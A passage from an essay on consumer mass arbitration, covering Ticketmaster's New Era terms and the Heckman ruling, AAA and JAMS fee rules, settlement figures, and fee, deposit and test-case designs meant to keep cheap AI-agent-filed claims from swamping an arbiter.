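Live Nation, the concert promoter that owns Ticketmaster, expected the same treatment and turned to New Era ADR, an arbitration company founded in 2020 that sold annual subscriptions to businesses. Live Nation became its first subscriber in June 2021, and New Era published its rules for mass claims later the same day. According to the Ninth Circuit, New Era and Live Nation's lawyers had worked closely together on those rules.

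Eleven days after Live Nation subscribed, Ticketmaster changed its terms to send all ticket disputes to New Era, including those about earlier purchases. Continuing to use the site counted as accepting the change, and customers often had to return to it to use digital tickets they had already bought.

New Era would group claims that shared an issue and give them to one arbitrator, who would decide three test cases. The claimants chose one, the company chose another, and the arbitrator determined how to pick the third. The results bound everyone else in the group, including people who filed later. But the hearings and awards were confidential, so the other claimants might first hear of a ruling when the company used it against them. To leave the group, a claimant had to show that their case had nothing in common with the test cases, without access to the test case files. Claimants also had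 no right to see the company's documents. An order for the company to change its conduct could be appealed, but a refusal to issue one could not.

In October 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that the agreement was unconscionable, meaning too one-sided to enforce under California law. It reasoned that a case can bind people who take no part in it only if they get notice, a chance to be heard and a right to opt out. Test cases could still meet that standard. Ana would probably get less protection from this doctrine than someone buying a concert ticket, because she bought her file for a firm.

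DoorDash and Ticketmaster tried to change the arbiter when claims had already arrived or were on their way. The Legal Context Protocol's hashes would make that harder, because Ana could prove which terms applied on the day she paid. But the hashes wouldn't stop Ben from naming a subscription arbiter in the terms from the start.

### The rules in 2026

JAMS and the American Arbitration Association, the two leading US arbitration providers, changed their rules and fees in 2024 to reduce what mass claims cost businesses, as the American Bar Association's *Managing Mass Arbitration Risk* (2026) explains.

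The association's rules for consumers apply once 25 similar claims arrive from coordinated lawyers. A "process arbitrator" first settles shared questions, such as whether the claims meet the filing requirements, and has 30 days to rule once the papers are in. The association usually picks the arbitrators who then decide each claim. Their awards are final and enforceable in court. The American Arbitration Association's *Consumer Mass Arbitration and Mediation Fee Schedule* (2026) sets these fees:

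| Stage | Claimants pay | Company pays |
|---|---|---|
| Filing, however many claims there are | $3,125 | $8,125 |
| Each claim that goes further | $125, or $75 after the first 500 | $325, falling in steps to $100 after the first 3,000 |
| Appointing an arbitrator, each claim | $50 or $75 | $450 or $600 |
| Before a decision, each claim | nothing | $600 |
| Arbitrator's time | nothing | $300 an hour |

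DoorDash's couriers would come under a separate fee schedule for workers, but the consumer fees illustrate the change. Under those, a company facing 5,010 claims would owe $8,125 at the start instead of $9.5 million. If all the claims went further, it would owe $876,000, and if every claim reached a decision, at least $6.1 million plus the arbitrators' pay. The new fees give the company time to contest the filings before the large bills arrive, but deciding 5,010 claims separately would still be expensive.

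Filing a single $40 claim still makes little sense. The winner doesn't get the fee back unless the law requires it or the other side's claim was frivolous or meant to harass, so a claimant who pays $125 to recover $40 loses money even if certain to win. A thousand such claims are worth filing only because of the fees they impose on the company. If all of them went past the first stage, the company would owe $287,500 in fees, while refunding every buyer would cost $40,000, so it would save money by settling even if 900 of the claims were bad. The claimants would owe $100,000 themselves, so the threat works only if somebody, typically their law firm, is ready to pay that.

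Most of these cases settle. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Mass Arbitration in Transition*, 72% of the consumer claims that got past the first stage and closed in 2025 settled, nearly all before an arbitrator was in place. Another 21% were withdrawn, and fewer than 1% ended in an award. Lawyers who defend companies complain in the National Law Review that the fees pressure companies to settle regardless of the merits. The low number of awards fits that complaint, but it would also fit companies settling good claims they saw no point in fighting.

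JAMS applies its mass arbitration rules to 75 or more claims, and only if the parties have agreed to those rules. The company pays about $5,000 to $7,500 in filing fees, according to Goodwin (2024). Neither JAMS nor the American Arbitration Association requires test cases. The law firm Bracewell (2026) reports that the association avoided them because they could bind future claimants who had taken no part, citing rulings such as Heckman.

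Under a California law in force since 2020, a company can also lose its right to arbitrate if it doesn't pay the arbitration fees within 30 days of the due date. According to Law360's *Courts Weigh Arb. Fee Fights 1 Year After Top Calif. Ruling*, employers no longer risk losing that right over an inadvertent delay, but they may have to show that the delay wasn't wilful or grossly negligent.

### Have AI-written claims arrived?

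The association's figures show no surge in claims so far. It received about 280,000 individual demands in mass cases in 2024 and just under 105,000 in 2025, while the number of mass arbitrations barely changed, from 92 to 88. A single filing of tens of thousands of demands can greatly change a year's total, and some claims may have settled early or gone elsewhere. The figures also don't separate claims written with AI from the rest, so we can't tell whether AI has begun to add to them. Disputes over small purchases go mostly to platforms and banks, where filing is free, so a rise would probably appear there first.

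The providers' main safeguard against careless filing is requiring a person to vouch for the claims. The American Arbitration Association's *Mass Arbitration Supplementary Rules* (2024) require an affirmation that the details of every claim are true to the best of the representative's knowledge, and JAMS's *Mass Arbitration Procedures and Guidelines* (2024) require a sworn declaration from the lawyer. A lawyer who signs 5,000 of these carelessly could lose their licence, a risk an AI agent doesn't face. The nearest equivalent for agents is Stone's rule that only a principal may file a claim, which works only if the principal reads the claim before approving it.

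The American Arbitration Association is making filing easier. Its *Mass Arbitration Services* page describes software connections that let a law firm's systems file cases and exchange documents directly. An AI agent's provider could plausibly use the same connections.

### How to keep bad claims out, and at whose expense

An arbiter that decides cases for $4 would remove most of the leverage that law firms had over DoorDash. Deciding 5,010 claims would cost about $20,000, compared with $11 million in opening fees in 2019, so the company could afford to fight bad claims. But when filing is cheap, the arbiter's mistakes cost more. Suppose the arbiter wrongly grants 10% of baseless $40 claims. If preparing a claim costs nothing and winners get their $1 fee back, each baseless claim earns its filer $3.10 on average. Such claims lose money on average only if the fee exceeds $4.44. In general,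 the fee must exceed *eS*/(1 − *e*), where *e* is the share of baseless claims that the arbiter grants and *S* is the amount claimed. This is also the minimum bet that keeps people honest in Schwartzbach's escrow.

Raising the fee is the simplest remedy, but it also blocks strong claims from people who can't spare the money, even if winners get it back. Suppose the fee is $40, refunded to winners, and the claim is also for $40. A company with a 51% chance of winning will file, because it comes out ahead over many cases. A buyer with a 95% chance can't file if they have only $30 until payday. Even a buyer who has the $40 may not want to risk it, since losing would double the loss.

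Fee waivers help with this. Consumers in California and New Jersey with incomes below three times the federal poverty guideline can have the association's fees waived, and consumers paid nothing in 17% of the mass cases that closed in 2025. But a waiver removes the fee that discourages those claimants from filing weak claims, and a dishonest filer could recruit people who qualify for one. An agent's provider could instead advance the fee for claims it thinks are good, because it can spread the losses over thousands of users. The provider would then decide which users get a hearing.

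A deposit that the loser forfeits has the same drawback for a poor claimant. Its advantage over a fee is that both sides can post one. If only Ana pays to file, Ben loses nothing by rejecting every complaint and waiting to see who pursues theirs. If each posts $10 and the winner takes both deposits, Ana should file when her chance of winning is above 17%, and Ben should contest the claim only when his is, so hopeless defences lose money just as hopeless claims do. But Ben also has to fund his deposits, and a new seller who faces 50 false claims at once would need $500 to answer them all.

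A limit on claims per account does not affect honest occasional buyers, but it hurts firms whose agents place thousands of orders a month unless it rises with the number of purchases. A person who can open many accounts can also avoid it easily, so the arbiter has to know the principal behind each agent. A limit on claims against any one seller would be worse, because it would protect the sellers who cheat the most people.

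Test cases suit disputes with a seller like Ben, who may have sold the same file to 1,000 buyers. All of their claims depend on what "current" means, and once an arbitrator has decided that, a program can work out each buyer's refund by counting stale records. If each buyer is owed $4.80, the claims total $4,800, and four hours of an arbitrator's time at $300 an hour would cost each buyer $1.20. Grouping the claims lets Ana afford a human arbitrator, whose fee would far exceed her refund if she paid it alone.

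Ben has $4,800 at stake in the test case, but the buyer who argues it has only $4.80, so the buyers' agents would have to pool money for one good advocate. Everyone in the group would also need to see the file and be free to leave, as the Heckman judges required. Test cases also help only when claims are alike. Law firms needed near-identical claims to keep their costs down, but an AI model can write 5,000 different complaints almost as cheaply as 5,000 copies, and no single ruling would decide all the different ones.

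Reputation can replace some of the money. An arbiter could charge $1 for a first claim and double the fee after every loss, returning to $1 after a win. If preparing a claim costs nothing, the chance of winning needed to make filing worthwhile rises from 2% to 5%, 9% and then 17%. Someone whose claims each have a 10% chance would give up after three losses in a row, having paid $7. An honest buyer with little money could still file for $1. This works only if a principal's record stays with them when they change agents, which a signed mandate would allow if the principal's identity had been checked. The rising fee is hardest on an honest buyer who loses several close cases in a row, and that buyer may have been right each time if the arbiter is biased towards sellers.
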